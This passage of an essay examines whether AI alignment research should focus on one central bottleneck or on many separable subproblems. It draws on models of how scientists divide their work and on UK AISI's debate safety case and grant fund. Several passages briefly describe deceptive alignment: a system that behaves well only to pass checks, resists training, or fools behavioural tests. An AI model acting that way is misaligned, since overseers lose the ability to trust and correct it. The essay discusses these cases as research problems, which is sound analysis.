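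The example also leaves out that general results may depend on specialised ones. Sotala described a toy model in which each batch of useful experimental findings makes possible some number of theoretical discoveries that generalise across them. Suppose each theory needs ten useful findings and the field has thirty, enough for three theories. Once there are enough theorists to find all three, another theorist mostly improves her own chance of finding one first. The field would gain more from another experimenter, whose findings could support a fourth theory. Sotala did not claim that real fields have too many theorists, and said he could easily imagine the opposite.

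### Models of how a field spreads its bets

Economists and philosophers of science have studied the related problem of how a community should divide its researchers between competing approaches. The models below show how much a field gains when its specialists spread out, and what might make them do so. They can't show whether a researcher should specialise, because none of them includes a general result.

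The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, considered scientists who can choose between two methods, each with a chance of success that depends on how many people work on it. As with the ten laboratories studying the liver and gut theories, the community may do better if some scientists work on the less promising method. Kitcher suggested that less noble motives can help. A scientist who wants credit for a discovery has a reason to leave a crowded method, where she would have to compete with many others for it.

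Competition for credit can spread researchers out only if a small group can make progress alone. Suppose again that the liver theory has a 50% chance of being right and the gut theory 30%, but that a single laboratory can settle either, and that those working on the right one have equal chances of winning the prize. If six work on the liver and four on the gut, each liver laboratory has an 8.3% chance of the prize and each gut laboratory 7.5%. No laboratory can improve its chance by switching, so the field stays divided. But suppose settling a theory takes five laboratories, as in the original example, and five work on each. A gut laboratory then has a 6% chance of the prize and could raise it to 8.3% by switching to the liver. Once it leaves, the remaining four can't settle the gut theory and have no reason to stay.

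In Kitcher's model, scientists know the odds from the start, but researchers usually learn them as they work. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts*, the economist Richard Nelson (1961) analysed developers who need only one working design and whose early estimates of cost and performance are unreliable. They can run several designs through a cheap first stage, compare the results, and finish only the best one.

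Suppose the cost of finishing a design is normally distributed, with a mean of $100 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. Developers can learn what a particular design would cost to finish by completing a first stage, which costs $5 million. Starting two designs and finishing the cheaper one saves about $11.3 million on average compared with starting one, well above the $5 million cost of the second trial. A third design saves another $5.6 million, slightly more than its trial costs, but a fourth saves only $3.7 million more, so the developers should start three. If the first stage revealed nothing about the cost of finishing, they should start only one, because they would have no basis for choosing among several.

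Nelson's argument for parallel bets is strongest when early work is cheap, the approaches differ a lot, and the first tests are informative. Alignment research meets the last condition poorly, because the field has no agreed test of success. General and specialised work don't always compete, since a better test would be a general result and would also make specialised work on every route more valuable, because researchers could give up bad routes sooner.

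Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon (2009) simulated scientists searching a grid in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*. Each square stands for one approach to a topic, and its height represents how significant that approach's results would be. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. Some scientists climbed whenever they could and ignored one another. "Followers" preferred squares that others had already visited, and "mavericks" avoided them. Communities of followers did worse than scientists who ignored one another, and communities of mavericks did far better than both. Adding mavericks to a community of followers also made the followers more productive.

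This result would support the critic, since mavericks do niche work that most colleagues would never use. But J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, identified errors behind Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions. They argued that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that the original simulations had not shown that a field should mix strategies. They also studied more rugged landscapes, where neighbouring approaches can differ greatly in value, and concluded that researchers there should be sceptical about the benefits of learning from one another. The case for mavericks therefore depends on the shape of the landscape, which nobody knows for alignment.

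Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) gives a different reason for researchers to disagree. Its simulated scientists choose repeatedly between two methods, like doctors choosing between two treatments. Each uses the method she believes is better and shares her results with her contacts. If everybody sees every result, an unlucky run can turn the whole community against the better method, and then nobody uses it again, so the mistake goes undiscovered. Communities with fewer connections take longer to agree but are right more often, because somebody is usually still using the method the others have dropped.

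Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. Some researchers suspected early on that bacteria cause ulcers, but most abandoned the idea after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that the bacterial theory was right. A few researchers stubborn enough to keep pursuing the theory might have found this out decades earlier.

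In Zollman's model, scientists with strong initial opinions also protect a community from early mistakes, but if they are both stubborn and poorly connected, they may keep using the worse method for too long. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that having fewer connections helps mainly when learning is hard, for instance when a community is small, each scientist collects little data, and the two methods are nearly equally good. Alignment may be such a field. If so, it has some reason to let a few people continue with approaches that most colleagues have given up, even when those approaches are more likely to fail than succeed.

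### What researchers in larger fields do

There are enough medical researchers to explore many directions at once. To find out whether they do, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, analysed millions of biomedical articles published over 30 years. They represented knowledge as a network of molecules and other entities, with a link between any two that have a published relationship. An entity with many links counts as important, and a proposed link counts as difficult if it joins entities that are far apart in the network. The researchers estimated how scientists choose new links, then simulated thousands of alternative strategies on part of the network to see which uncovered that part with the fewest experiments.

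Scientists mostly chose conservatively, adding links near molecules that were already important, and they became more conservative over time. This worked well early in the network's exploration but poorly once the area was mature. Rzhetsky and colleagues found that taking more risks, repeating fewer experiments and publishing failures would speed up discovery considerably. Like the random specialists in the twenty-route example, the scientists duplicated work they could have spread out, and in one respect they did worse than random because they were drawn to the same few places.

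That is a reason to discount headcount when judging whether a field has few researchers. A thousand people studying one famous molecule may cover less of the solution space than a hundred studying different ones. But the simulations measure how fast scientists find links, and every link continues to count once found. In a field like alignment as Wentworth sees it, most links would lose their value once somebody solved the central problem, so finding them faster might not bring the solution much closer.

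Other work on biomedicine supports the same conclusion. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports that scientists combine only a small percentage of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases into new discoveries, and do so faster when the facts are already close together in the citation network. Some of the unused combinations may be worthless, since many would lead to negative results. In *A crowded frontier*, Evans attributes part of the crowding to the rapid circulation of new findings, because researchers who read the same advances tend to imagine the same next steps.

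This resembles the overconnected communities in Zollman's model, and some evidence suggests that connections also affect reliability. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* compares tens of thousands of published claims about how drugs affect genes with the results of large-scale experiments. Claims from scattered communities, which used more varied methods and earlier knowledge, were more likely to match the experimental results than claims from closely connected ones. This is a correlation, so it can't show that cutting connections would make a field more reliable.

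Large fields may also change direction less easily. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They measured how unequally citations were spread among each subject's papers, and how much the ranking of its fifty most-cited papers changed from year to year. When a subject had many new papers each year, its most-cited papers tended to keep their rank and receive a larger share of the citations. Scholars in such subjects had difficulty getting new work read unless it cited already famous papers, and a promising new paper could seldom gain attention gradually.

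If field size causes this, a small field has an advantage that the twenty-route example leaves out. Its members can still notice an unexpected result and move towards it, so a specialised result that turns out to be right is less likely to go unused. In a very large field, someone may find the right route but too few colleagues may notice.

But size may not be the cause. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplement that the passage of time could explain both the growth in papers and the concentration of citations. Researchers in a new field may try many directions until they settle on a fruitful one, and that success may then attract more researchers. In that case, a stable set of leading papers is partly a sign that the field found something good. Alignment is young and small, so comparing it with large, old fields can't show whether age or size matters. Citations also measure attention,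 which can move away from correct results as well as towards them.

Individual institutions sometimes explore more than their fields do. An economist studied how a group of large laboratories, which spent about $1.3 billion between 2000 and 2015, chose between familiar and less familiar projects. The laboratories explored the less familiar projects extensively, and this greatly increased their productivity. Presumably it helped that a laboratory chooses its own projects and keeps what it learns, which gives it the coordination that a random set of specialists lacks.

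### Whether more researchers bring a solution sooner

All these comparisons are based on the assumption that a larger field can do more. In *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack* (2023), Nate Soares argues that a larger field may not lead to a solution to alignment much sooner. He says that researchers "stack" if, for example, a team four times as large finishes the job in about a quarter of the time, and he thinks that the leading alignment researchers don't. A talented newcomer with her own vision usually pursues a new direction instead of speeding up anyone already at work. Soares thinks that Wentworth's arrival did not really speed up the research of Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, two earlier leaders in the field. Assistants and practical support might make a researcher with such a vision about twice as fast.

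Soares doesn't regard this as a mistake, since many fields grew out of individuals who went their own way and attracted followers later, but it worries him. In what he calls a crude toy model, every leading researcher's direction would succeed after 30 years of study, so the solution arrives 30 years after the first of them started, no matter how many others join.

Soares acknowledges that real paths have different lengths, so newcomers should help at least a little. Suppose each direction takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. One researcher needs 30 years on average. If three start together in different directions, the first to finish needs 20 years on average, and with seven it is 15. If the work of seven researchers stacked perfectly, they would need little more than four years. Parallel search saves time, but each additional researcher saves less than the one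 before, and no number of them can finish in under ten years. Researchers who join late save even less, because an earlier starter may finish first.

Soares's model assumes that every direction succeeds, so it leaves out one way that more researchers can help. If each direction has an independent 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%. Researchers who pursue additional directions therefore make a solution much more likely, even if they don't make it arrive sooner.

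One reader replied to Soares with a comparison from statistics. Statisticians often use programs that move through a range of possible answers and spend more time near the better ones. Running several at once explores the range faster, but each needs a minimum running time before its output is useful, so past a certain number another one adds little. The reader compared leading researchers to programs that tend to move in good directions, and thought that alignment was still far from having too many of them. In a crowded field, the reader reasoned, even very productive people would routinely find that somebody had already examined their ideas. The reader was an outsider and was only guessing about alignment, but alignment researchers could test the guess by recording how often this happens to them.

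Kat Woods and Amber Dawn Ace were more hopeful, suggesting that one of the field's new researchers might be only a year from a crucial insight. A commenter on their post objected that the number of people in a field is not a good guide to its progress. Both could be right, because each newcomer may have a small chance of finding a short path to the solution even if the average newcomer brings it hardly any closer.

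If leading researchers don't speed one another up, everyone else has to choose between helping one of them and making something they can all use. Suppose there are ten directions, only one of which will succeed, after 30 years. Doubling one leader's speed saves 15 years if that leader is pursuing the right direction, so helping a leader chosen at random saves 1.5 years on average. A tool that shortens every direction by three years always saves three. Helping one leader therefore saves more time on average only if the chance of picking the right one is above 20%. In Soares's version every direction succeeds, so helping any one leader saves the full 15 years.

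## Are hard problems made of many separable small ones?

Soares and Wentworth both picture a field in which progress depends on somebody solving a central problem. Ryan Greenblatt objects that many fields have no such problem. In these fields, he says, most of the work slightly improves small components that fit together easily and seldom interact in complicated ways.

His main example is making AI systems more capable with today's methods. Some people collect and filter better training data. Others improve the architecture (the layout of the neural network) or the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's values during training). Others write faster code or design faster hardware. Somebody who speeds up the code doesn't need to know how the data team filters its text, and her work is still useful if the team changes its approach.

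Greenblatt adds that these improvements mostly multiply. If five teams each make their component 20% more effective, the whole becomes about two and a half times as effective, even though no single team made a large improvement. In Wentworth's slow program, by contrast, the times of the steps add up, so one slow step limits how much speeding up the others can help. People can dispute how much of AI's progress came from small gains, but a field could advance quickly if its small gains multiply.

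Greenblatt also lists medicine, mechanical engineering, education, computer chess and SAT solving (writing programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true). He grants that each of these fields has had at least one paradigm change that made much earlier work worthless. But he thinks such changes are rare in many fields, and he isn't sure that AI safety will have one before AI systems can fully replace human researchers.

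### Centrality as a story told afterwards

The critic who argued with javanotmocha went further than Greenblatt. They suspected that fields mostly consist of many problems, and that people call one of them central to tell a story or make sense of past progress. They gave the example of ageing, which a biologist could call the bottleneck in medicine because it may contribute to many diseases. But research on those diseases consists of small problems that don't directly concern ageing, and the critic saw little use in judging each result by whether it would fit a solution to ageing.

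The critic is right about ageing, but the example doesn't show that problems only ever look central in hindsight. Ageing may be a common cause of heart disease, cancer and dementia, so treating it would reduce all three. That doesn't make it a bottleneck, because doctors can prevent a stroke by lowering a patient's blood pressure without understanding ageing. Researchers can check whether a problem is a bottleneck today by asking whether other work has stalled for lack of a solution. When a disease has no known cause and doctors can only treat its symptoms, they already know what is missing.

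Another commenter thought most fields have central questions instead of a central bottleneck, and spend years divided between two possible answers. Sometimes one answer wins, as when oxygen replaced phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. In other cases both answers turn out to be right, as when two early versions of quantum mechanics proved equivalent. The commenter compared research to planning a drive with a map that shows roads but not where they meet, so people have to drive down each road to see whether it joins the next. In this view nobody's work is wasted, though the people who find the connecting roads get nearly all the credit.

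In this version of the parable, the others would have learned from the Subproblem Solver's trip from Monterey to San Luis Obispo whether the coastal road connects, even if they took the I-5. But knowing this would have helped only while they were still deciding between the two roads, before Alice settled on the I-5.

### Whether Wentworth's reply can be tested

Wentworth told Greenblatt that fields basically always have a big, hard central problem. In some, including deep learning, he said, people have already solved it, and only small pieces of progress remain. He added that any problem the current paradigm can't solve is also a central problem, and that small gains within the paradigm probably won't carry over to whatever replaces it.

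Greenblatt answered that many people in such fields did not recognise at the time that somebody had solved the central problem. If people can be wrong about this for years, researchers may reasonably build on a paradigm before they can show that it is good enough. Alignment researchers could already have the basic method they need without knowing it. But they could as easily make the opposite mistake and take a run of small gains as a sign that they have solved the central problem.

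As it stands, Wentworth's reply fits almost any field. He can say that a field has solved its central problem if small contributions add up, and that it hasn't if they don't. His further remark makes a counterexample even harder to find, because every field has something its current methods can't do.

SAT solving shows the difficulty. The obvious candidate for its central problem is finding a method that works quickly on every formula. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Yet SAT solvers have improved so much that the best can handle some formulas with millions of variables. Wentworth could name a different central problem, such as how a solver can learn from its dead ends, which researchers worked out in the 1990s. That would be a sensible choice. But he would be choosing it because later solvers built on that technique, which is what the critic meant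 by a story told afterwards.

Someone could test Wentworth's reply by naming a field's central problem in advance, saying what would count as solving it, and predicting that most contributions made before the solution will lose their value while later ones will accumulate. If small contributions accumulated for decades before the solution and kept their value afterwards, that would count against Wentworth. Without such a prediction, his reply can't be used as evidence about alignment, because he and Greenblatt can each describe every field on Greenblatt's list in their own terms.

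### Robotics over five years and over fifty

A mechanical engineer who now works in AI governance disputed Greenblatt's description of mechanical engineering, arguing that when engineers develop something new, such as a surgical robot, the bottleneck is usually working out the requirements. They have to decide which surgical tools the robot should hold and how far its arms should move, and if they get this wrong, even the best design will be wrong. In more standardised work, such as aerospace or heating systems, engineers know the requirements much better, and the bottleneck may well be many small things.

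Somebody pointed out that a surgical robot is a single application, and that progress in robotics as a whole might look different. The engineer agreed that it looks more like many small advances, but thought that one or a few large bottlenecks often hold robotics back in any period of about five years. At the moment these are mostly batteries and the machine learning that lets robots see. Ten or fifteen years ago the bottleneck may have been how quickly processors could respond, or how much power a motor could produce for its size, and before that it may have been gearboxes. Each was a serious obstacle until it became good enough, after which engineers made only minor improvements to it.

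If this history is right, it could support both Greenblatt and Wentworth. Robotics has nearly always had a bottleneck, as Wentworth would expect. But solving one bottleneck seldom seems to have made work on the others useless, since a robot that sees better can still use a good gearbox. Better motors would have helped little while gearboxes were the bottleneck, but they would have become valuable once gearboxes improved.

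A field can have a dominant bottleneck and still be separable. In such a field, only Wentworth's argument from opportunity cost counts against working on other problems. How much it matters that this work may go unused for years depends on how much time the field has. A robotics engineer can wait ten years for someone to need her motor, but alignment researchers who expect very capable systems within five years have more reason to care about the bottleneck in that period.

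### What makes problems separable

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explained why so many complicated things consist of parts that are stable on their own. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who build watches with 1,000 parts each and must often stop to answer the phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger group, and joins ten of the larger groups into a watch. When the phone rings, Hora loses only the group he is working on.

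If there is a 1% chance of a phone call each time a watchmaker adds a piece, Tempus has to add about 2.3 million pieces for every watch he finishes, and Hora fewer than 1,200. A watch therefore takes Tempus about 2,000 times as long. Simon thought evolution had favoured stable parts for the same reason.

Greenblatt's fields resemble Hora's workshop, because people there can finish a component and rely on it while everything else changes. But Hora knew the design of the watch before he assembled the first component. In a field with no agreed design for a solution, researchers can produce sound results that never become part of one. This is Wentworth's worry about specialised results, and it applies even when the components are stable.

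Simon thought that the parts of real systems affect one another at least a little. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example was a well-insulated building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, those in the same room soon even out, while the rooms still differ from one another. Several days later, the whole building is at one temperature. Somebody predicting what happens in one room could therefore ignore the other rooms over a few hours, but not over a week.

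In research, one team might train an AI system to answer honestly while another develops a tool that reads the system's concepts from its network. The teams can work independently for months. But if the new training changes how the network stores those concepts, the tool may stop working, and the second team will find out only when somebody tries it on the newly trained system. Working in parallel without trouble for a short period is therefore weak evidence that two subproblems are separable.

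Separability also affects how long a search takes. Suppose a method has three steps, each with ten options, only one of which is right. If researchers can test each step separately, they need at most 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 trials. If an option works only in the right combination with the other two, they may need to try all 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. If two of the steps interact and the third doesn't, they need at most 100 + 10 = 110 trials, so even partial separability can make the search much shorter.

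The researchers can reach the lower figure only if they can test each step separately. If the only available test shows whether the finished method works, a wrong option in any step makes the whole method fail, and the researchers can't tell which step was wrong. They may then still need 1,000 trials, even if the three steps don't affect one another. Alignment has no agreed test, so its subproblems are harder to separate in practice, even if they are independent in principle.

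The order of the work matters too. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Jacob Steinhardt (2018) recommends starting with the tasks that give the most information for the time they take, rather than working in order of difficulty or starting with the quickest. He measures this information by, for example, how likely each task is to fail. Suppose a project needs two parts, each of which takes a month to try. One has a 10% chance of failing and the other a 90% chance. If a researcher starts with the safer part, the project will take her 1.9 months on average, because she will usually go on to the second part and then see it fail. If she starts with the riskier part, the average is 1.1 months.

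Steinhardt says that he made little progress for over a year before he adopted this approach, and then completed a project every four months on average, though he also made other changes. His advice often leads people to work on the same part of a project as Wentworth's does, because the hardest part is often the one most likely to fail. But his reason is what people learn from working on that part, so the advice is still good even when all the parts are separable.

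### How the parts combine

Researchers who agree on what the subproblems are may still disagree about which to work on, because the choice depends on how the parts contribute to success.

Suppose a plan needs three parts, all of which must work, and their chances of working are 90%, 90% and 10%. If these chances are independent, the plan has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1% chance of success. Raising one of the strong parts from 90% to 100% increases this to 9%, while raising the weak part from 10% to 20% doubles it to 16.2%. Both changes add ten percentage points to one part, but the second increases the plan's chance of success by nine times as much.

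This supports Wentworth less firmly than it first appears to. If those ten points are more than nine times as hard to gain on the weak part as on a strong one, improving the strong part is the better choice. The example also shows why Greenblatt can agree that components multiply and still see no bottleneck. A probability can't rise above 100%, so the strong parts have almost no room to improve. Hardware and data have no such limit in sight, and doubling the effectiveness of either doubles the overall result.

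Suppose a developer has three independent safeguards, any one of which is enough to prevent a disaster, and each fails half the time. All three fail together 12.5% of the time. Halving the failure rate of any one safeguard halves the total, to 6.25%. This holds even if one safeguard fails half the time and another only once in a hundred, so there is no reason to look for the weakest. The developer should improve whichever safeguard's failure rate she can halve most easily.

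That reasoning depends on the safeguards being independent. If there is a 5% chance of a flaw that defeats all of them at once, the total risk with three safeguards is about 17%. With ten it is still about 5.1%, and adding more can't bring it below 5%. One such flaw could be that an AI system knows how its developers check it and behaves well only to pass. The shared flaw is then a bottleneck, even though the safeguards looked like separate problems.

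Risks can also add up, when each is enough to cause a disaster on its own. Here the rule is to work on whichever part shrinks fastest, as proposed by Mark Xu, the alignment researcher who criticised Wentworth's essay on small gains. Suppose three kinds of failure have chances of 20%, 6% and 2%, and only one can happen, so the total risk is 28%. If a year's work could cut either the largest risk to 19% or the middle one to 3%, working on the middle one would bring the total down to 25%, and working on the largest only to 27%.

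Xu points out the opposite mistake to the one Wentworth warned about, which is to assume that a very large risk is always worth an attempt. He regards deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training while pursuing other goals, as a possible bottleneck for several approaches, but he thinks researchers can still reduce the risk of failing in other ways. He doubts that people can reliably predict where bottlenecks will be, but he supports anyone who believes they have found one and tries to remove it.

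Greenblatt and Wentworth seem to disagree about which of these cases alignment resembles. Greenblatt thinks that careful, laborious use of current strategies could reduce the risk of handing control to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, and that he could be persuaded of a considerably lower figure. On this view, each improvement reduces the risk somewhat, even if it wouldn't handle the worst case. Wentworth finds it hard to imagine this working. He says that people must be able to recognise AI work that looks fine but isn't, and must also make sure that an aligned system's more powerful descendants stay aligned. If both are necessary and nearly unsolved, improving everything else barely changes the chance of success.

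### Treating alignment as many problems

In 2022 the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued for diversified research in a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They thought that many factors contribute to a complex system's safety, and that the field shouldn't expect one solution to be enough. Their argument, much like Nelson's, supports pursuing several approaches, but it doesn't show that the results can be combined.

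A more detailed attempt began in May 2025, when UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published its alignment team's research agenda. The team starts with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Nobody can write a complete one for very capable AI, so the team writes sketches and looks for gaps in them. It expects many gaps to become well-defined questions in existing fields such as theoretical computer science. It can then pay specialists in those fields to work on these questions, including people who have never studied alignment.

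The first sketch concerned *debate*, a training method in which AI systems argue about a question and the rules are meant to make honest, accurate answers the winning strategy. A developer who relied on debate would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers if they play it well enough.
3. The systems will behave in much the same way after release.
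4. For the intended use, it is safe enough if their answers are correct most of the time.

The team also identified smaller problems within these claims. One is to find the circumstances in which a system would behave badly. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks can work on this without decoding a whole network, and those who work on debate can assume for now that somebody will solve it. Another problem is that a system might deliberately avoid certain behaviour in training so that training can't reinforce it, and researchers need a way to prevent this. The team also wants debate rules that still work when human judges make systematic mistakes.

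UK AISI describes most of these questions as "parallelizable and modular", because people can understand each one without the full picture and work on it without waiting for answers to the others. It estimates that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment using only the problems already available.

But answers to questions that can be studied separately aren't necessarily valuable on their own. The safety case for debate needs all four claims to be true. Suppose developers are 95% sure of three and 30% sure of the fourth, and the four are independent. The case then has a 26% chance of being right, and certainty about the first three would raise that only to 30%. The agenda also acknowledges that dependencies between areas of alignment research are often hard to spot, and that the most useful research depends on what others are doing.

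One of its problems looks much like a bottleneck. A dishonest debater can sometimes quickly build an argument with a flaw that an honest opponent would need an impossibly long time to find. Theory predicts that until researchers solve this problem, training by debate will not make systems even approximately honest. The claim that the game rewards correct answers would then fail, and so would the case, even if researchers made progress on the other three problems.

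Some of the work might still be useful elsewhere. A commenter on the agenda didn't expect debate to succeed, but thought it had led the team to broadly useful subproblems. A team member agreed that it was important for some of the ideas to be independent of debate. By that standard, a method for stopping systems from resisting their training is more general than a theorem about one set of debate rules, although both came from the same safety case.

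UK AISI also created a fund, the Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. By then its backers had raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems. In another, a group at Stanford is developing an optimiser that makes the outcome of training easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing a different kind of AI system intended to be safe from the start. The optimiser could be a component of many solutions, but LawZero's project is closer to a complete alternative.

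The funders don't all support such a mixture for the same reason. UK AISI emphasises that people can solve many of the problems in parallel. OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, gave a reason much closer to Wentworth's. BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company's view that progress may depend on "fundamental breakthroughs that change the shape of the alignment problem". OpenAI therefore wanted to support research that would matter even if today's dominant methods stopped working. A varied set of projects makes sense on either view, so the fund's existence isn't evidence that the problems are separable.

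Resolution, a new non-profit, combines its projects differently from the debate safety case. It plans a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets. All of them could fail, but any success would give people more confidence, before they train a system, that it will be aligned. If the bets all relied on the same mistaken assumption, however, they could fail together, like the safeguards with a shared flaw. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a grant several times the size of the Alignment Project.

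Someone also has to check that separate results still hold when combined. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists two ways in which a research programme run largely by AI systems could approve a misaligned system, through undetected errors in individual results or through mistakes in combining them. Checking each result carefully is therefore not enough. RESI, a new research institute whose founders include cryptographers, plans to study whether safety guarantees still hold when a system becomes part of a larger one with other models, tools and people. If the guarantees often fail, combining the solutions could be the hardest subproblem, and it can't be finished until the others are solved.

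The debate programme has produced some results. The papers UK AISI lists include the safety case sketch, an approach to systematic human error, and a new form of debate intended to overcome the problem of arguments with hidden flaws. The new form may work only if small errors along the way don't overturn the correct answer, and the team still has to find out how often real questions meet that condition. The 60 grants date only from February 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

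Debate is one form of *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems on work that people can't easily judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that scalable oversight has progressed in limited settings, but that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production. UK AISI has shown that specialists can take on parts of alignment as separate questions. Nobody will know how much of that work has to be redone until somebody assembles the answers into a complete safety case.

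## Can anyone find the bottleneck before it is solved?

A researcher can follow Wentworth's advice only if she can tell where the bottleneck is. Mark Xu doubts that people can predict this reliably. He says that when a project involves a lot of technical and philosophical uncertainty, people find the obstacles by trying many things and seeing what works. He accepts that seeing a bottleneck in advance, if there is one, would be very valuable, but he doesn't think the historical record shows that thinking alone is a reliable way to find it.

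Xu also thinks that work on any part of the problem is informative when nobody knows where the bottleneck is. A successful attempt makes that part less likely to be the bottleneck, and a failed one makes it more likely.

Suppose researchers think there is a 40% chance that their field's bottleneck lies in one part of the problem. A good team would succeed there 90% of the time if the bottleneck is elsewhere and 10% of the time if it is there. If the team succeeds, the chance that the bottleneck is there falls from 40% to about 7%. If the team fails, it rises to about 86%. Either result gives everyone else a much better idea of what to do next. But if the chance was only 10% at the start, the team will probably succeed, and that success only lowers the chance to about 1%. So even if every attempt is informative, it helps to think first about where the bottleneck might be.

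A failure is weaker evidence that a part is the bottleneck if the team often fails on other parts too. If the team succeeds only half the time on parts that are not the bottleneck, a failure raises the chance that this part is the bottleneck from 40% to just 55%. Steinhardt warns that people who try an approach and fail tend to conclude that it doesn't work, when they may have tried only one of a thousand ways to carry it out.

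A success is weak evidence if the test would miss a failure. Suppose the suspected bottleneck is deceptive alignment, and the team tests its solution by watching how the trained system behaves. A deceptive system would behave well too, so the team might report success 90% of the time whether or not it has solved the problem. A success would then leave the chance at 40%. Because alignment has no agreed test, Xu's argument is strongest for the parts of the field where failures are easy to see.

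Wentworth replied that lacking information about where the bottlenecks are is generally a reasonable objection to focusing on them, but he thinks people have enough information in alignment. Xu answered, with some amusement, that their real disagreement was probably about how people know when they have enough information to know, or even about how uncertain they should be when they think they know.

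In *So you want to make marginal progress*, Wentworth calls it "extremely obvious and very overdetermined" that a paradigm shift will invalidate much existing AI safety work before superintelligence arrives. He could be right about this and still be wrong about where the bottleneck is.

### Which part to try first

If researchers have to find the obstacles by trying things, the order in which they try things matters. Steinhardt used to start with the parts of a project he already knew how to do. Often he then reached the hard part and met an obstacle that forced him to scrap the plan and most of the finished work. For instance, he might spend a while making sure an algorithm had the right statistical properties, then realise it wasn't flexible enough for realistic cases.

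*Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* describes two methods for ordering tasks when all of them must succeed. In one example, a researcher has an easy task and a hard one, and will abandon the project if either fails.

| Task | Chance of success | Time needed | Average time saved by doing it first | Failure rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 30 minutes | 24 minutes | 0.0035 |
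| Hard | 40% | 240 minutes | 18 minutes | 0.0038 |

The first method assumes she learns whether a task has failed only at the end of it. If she starts with the easy task, there is a 10% chance that it fails and saves her the 240 minutes the hard one takes, or 24 minutes on average. If she starts with the hard task, there is a 60% chance that it fails and saves her the 30 minutes the easy one takes, or 18 minutes on average. She should therefore start with the easy task, even though the hard one is six times as likely to fail.

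Steinhardt says this method soon becomes impractical with more tasks, because the researcher would have to compare every possible order, and ten tasks can be ordered in more than three million ways. But the researcher can avoid these comparisons by dividing each task's chance of failure by the time it takes and starting with the task that has the highest result. Here the result is 0.1/30, or 0.0033, for the easy task and 0.6/240, or 0.0025, for the hard one.

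The second method assumes that a failure can show up at any moment, and is as likely in one minute of work as in the next. A task with chance of success p that takes time T then has a failure rate of

−ln(p)/T

where ln is the natural logarithm. This comes to about 0.0035 per minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one. The researcher should start with the highest rate, so now the hard task goes first.

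The methods disagree because they assume different things about when she learns that a task will fail. Under the first assumption, a hard task that is going to fail always takes her four hours. Under the second, it takes about 100 minutes on average, so trying it early uses less time. The difference matters most for tasks that are likely to fail, since −ln(p) is close to the chance of failure, 1 − p, when that chance is small and well above it when it is large. Steinhardt expects both assumptions to be somewhat wrong in practice.

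In this example, the better order saves only six minutes under the first assumption and a little over one minute under the second. A small change in the numbers can also reverse the answer. If the hard task took two hours instead of four, or the easy one had a 95% chance of success, the first method would also put the hard task first.

"Hardest first" is therefore only an approximation. People call a task hard because it is likely to fail, because it takes a long time, or both. A task that is likely to fail should come early, but a long one should come late, so that the researcher can skip it if something else fails. Steinhardt compares a tricky 12-hour calculation that has a 90% chance of success with an unfamiliar two-hour task that has a 65% chance. Many people would call the calculation harder, but starting with it saves only 12 minutes on average, while starting with the unfamiliar task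 saves 4.2 hours.

Steinhardt's main advice is to run a quick test of every part before completing any of them. For example, downloading a large dataset and preparing it for training a model might take days. A researcher can first download a few thousand examples, read some of them, and calculate a few statistics to see whether the data are suitable.

In the two-task example, a quick test would save far more time than choosing the right order. Suppose a 20-minute test catches three-quarters of the cases in which the hard task would fail, and failures otherwise show up only at the end. The project then takes about 155 minutes on average with the test, compared with 246 without it.

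Another of his techniques is close to a direct search for the bottleneck. If one component of a system is difficult to build, the researcher can temporarily replace it with a version that cheats, perhaps by looking up the correct answers. If the whole system still performs badly, a perfect version of that component would not have been enough. Alignment researchers can do something similar on paper by imagining a tool that reads every concept in a network perfectly and asking whether the rest of their plan would then work.

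Steinhardt admits that he invented the numbers in his examples and that nobody can estimate real ones that accurately. In his own work he sorts tasks into rough ranges of probability. His method also needs a list of the parts, and in a field like alignment, the part most likely to fail may be one that nobody has thought to list.

### The case for starting with the hardest part

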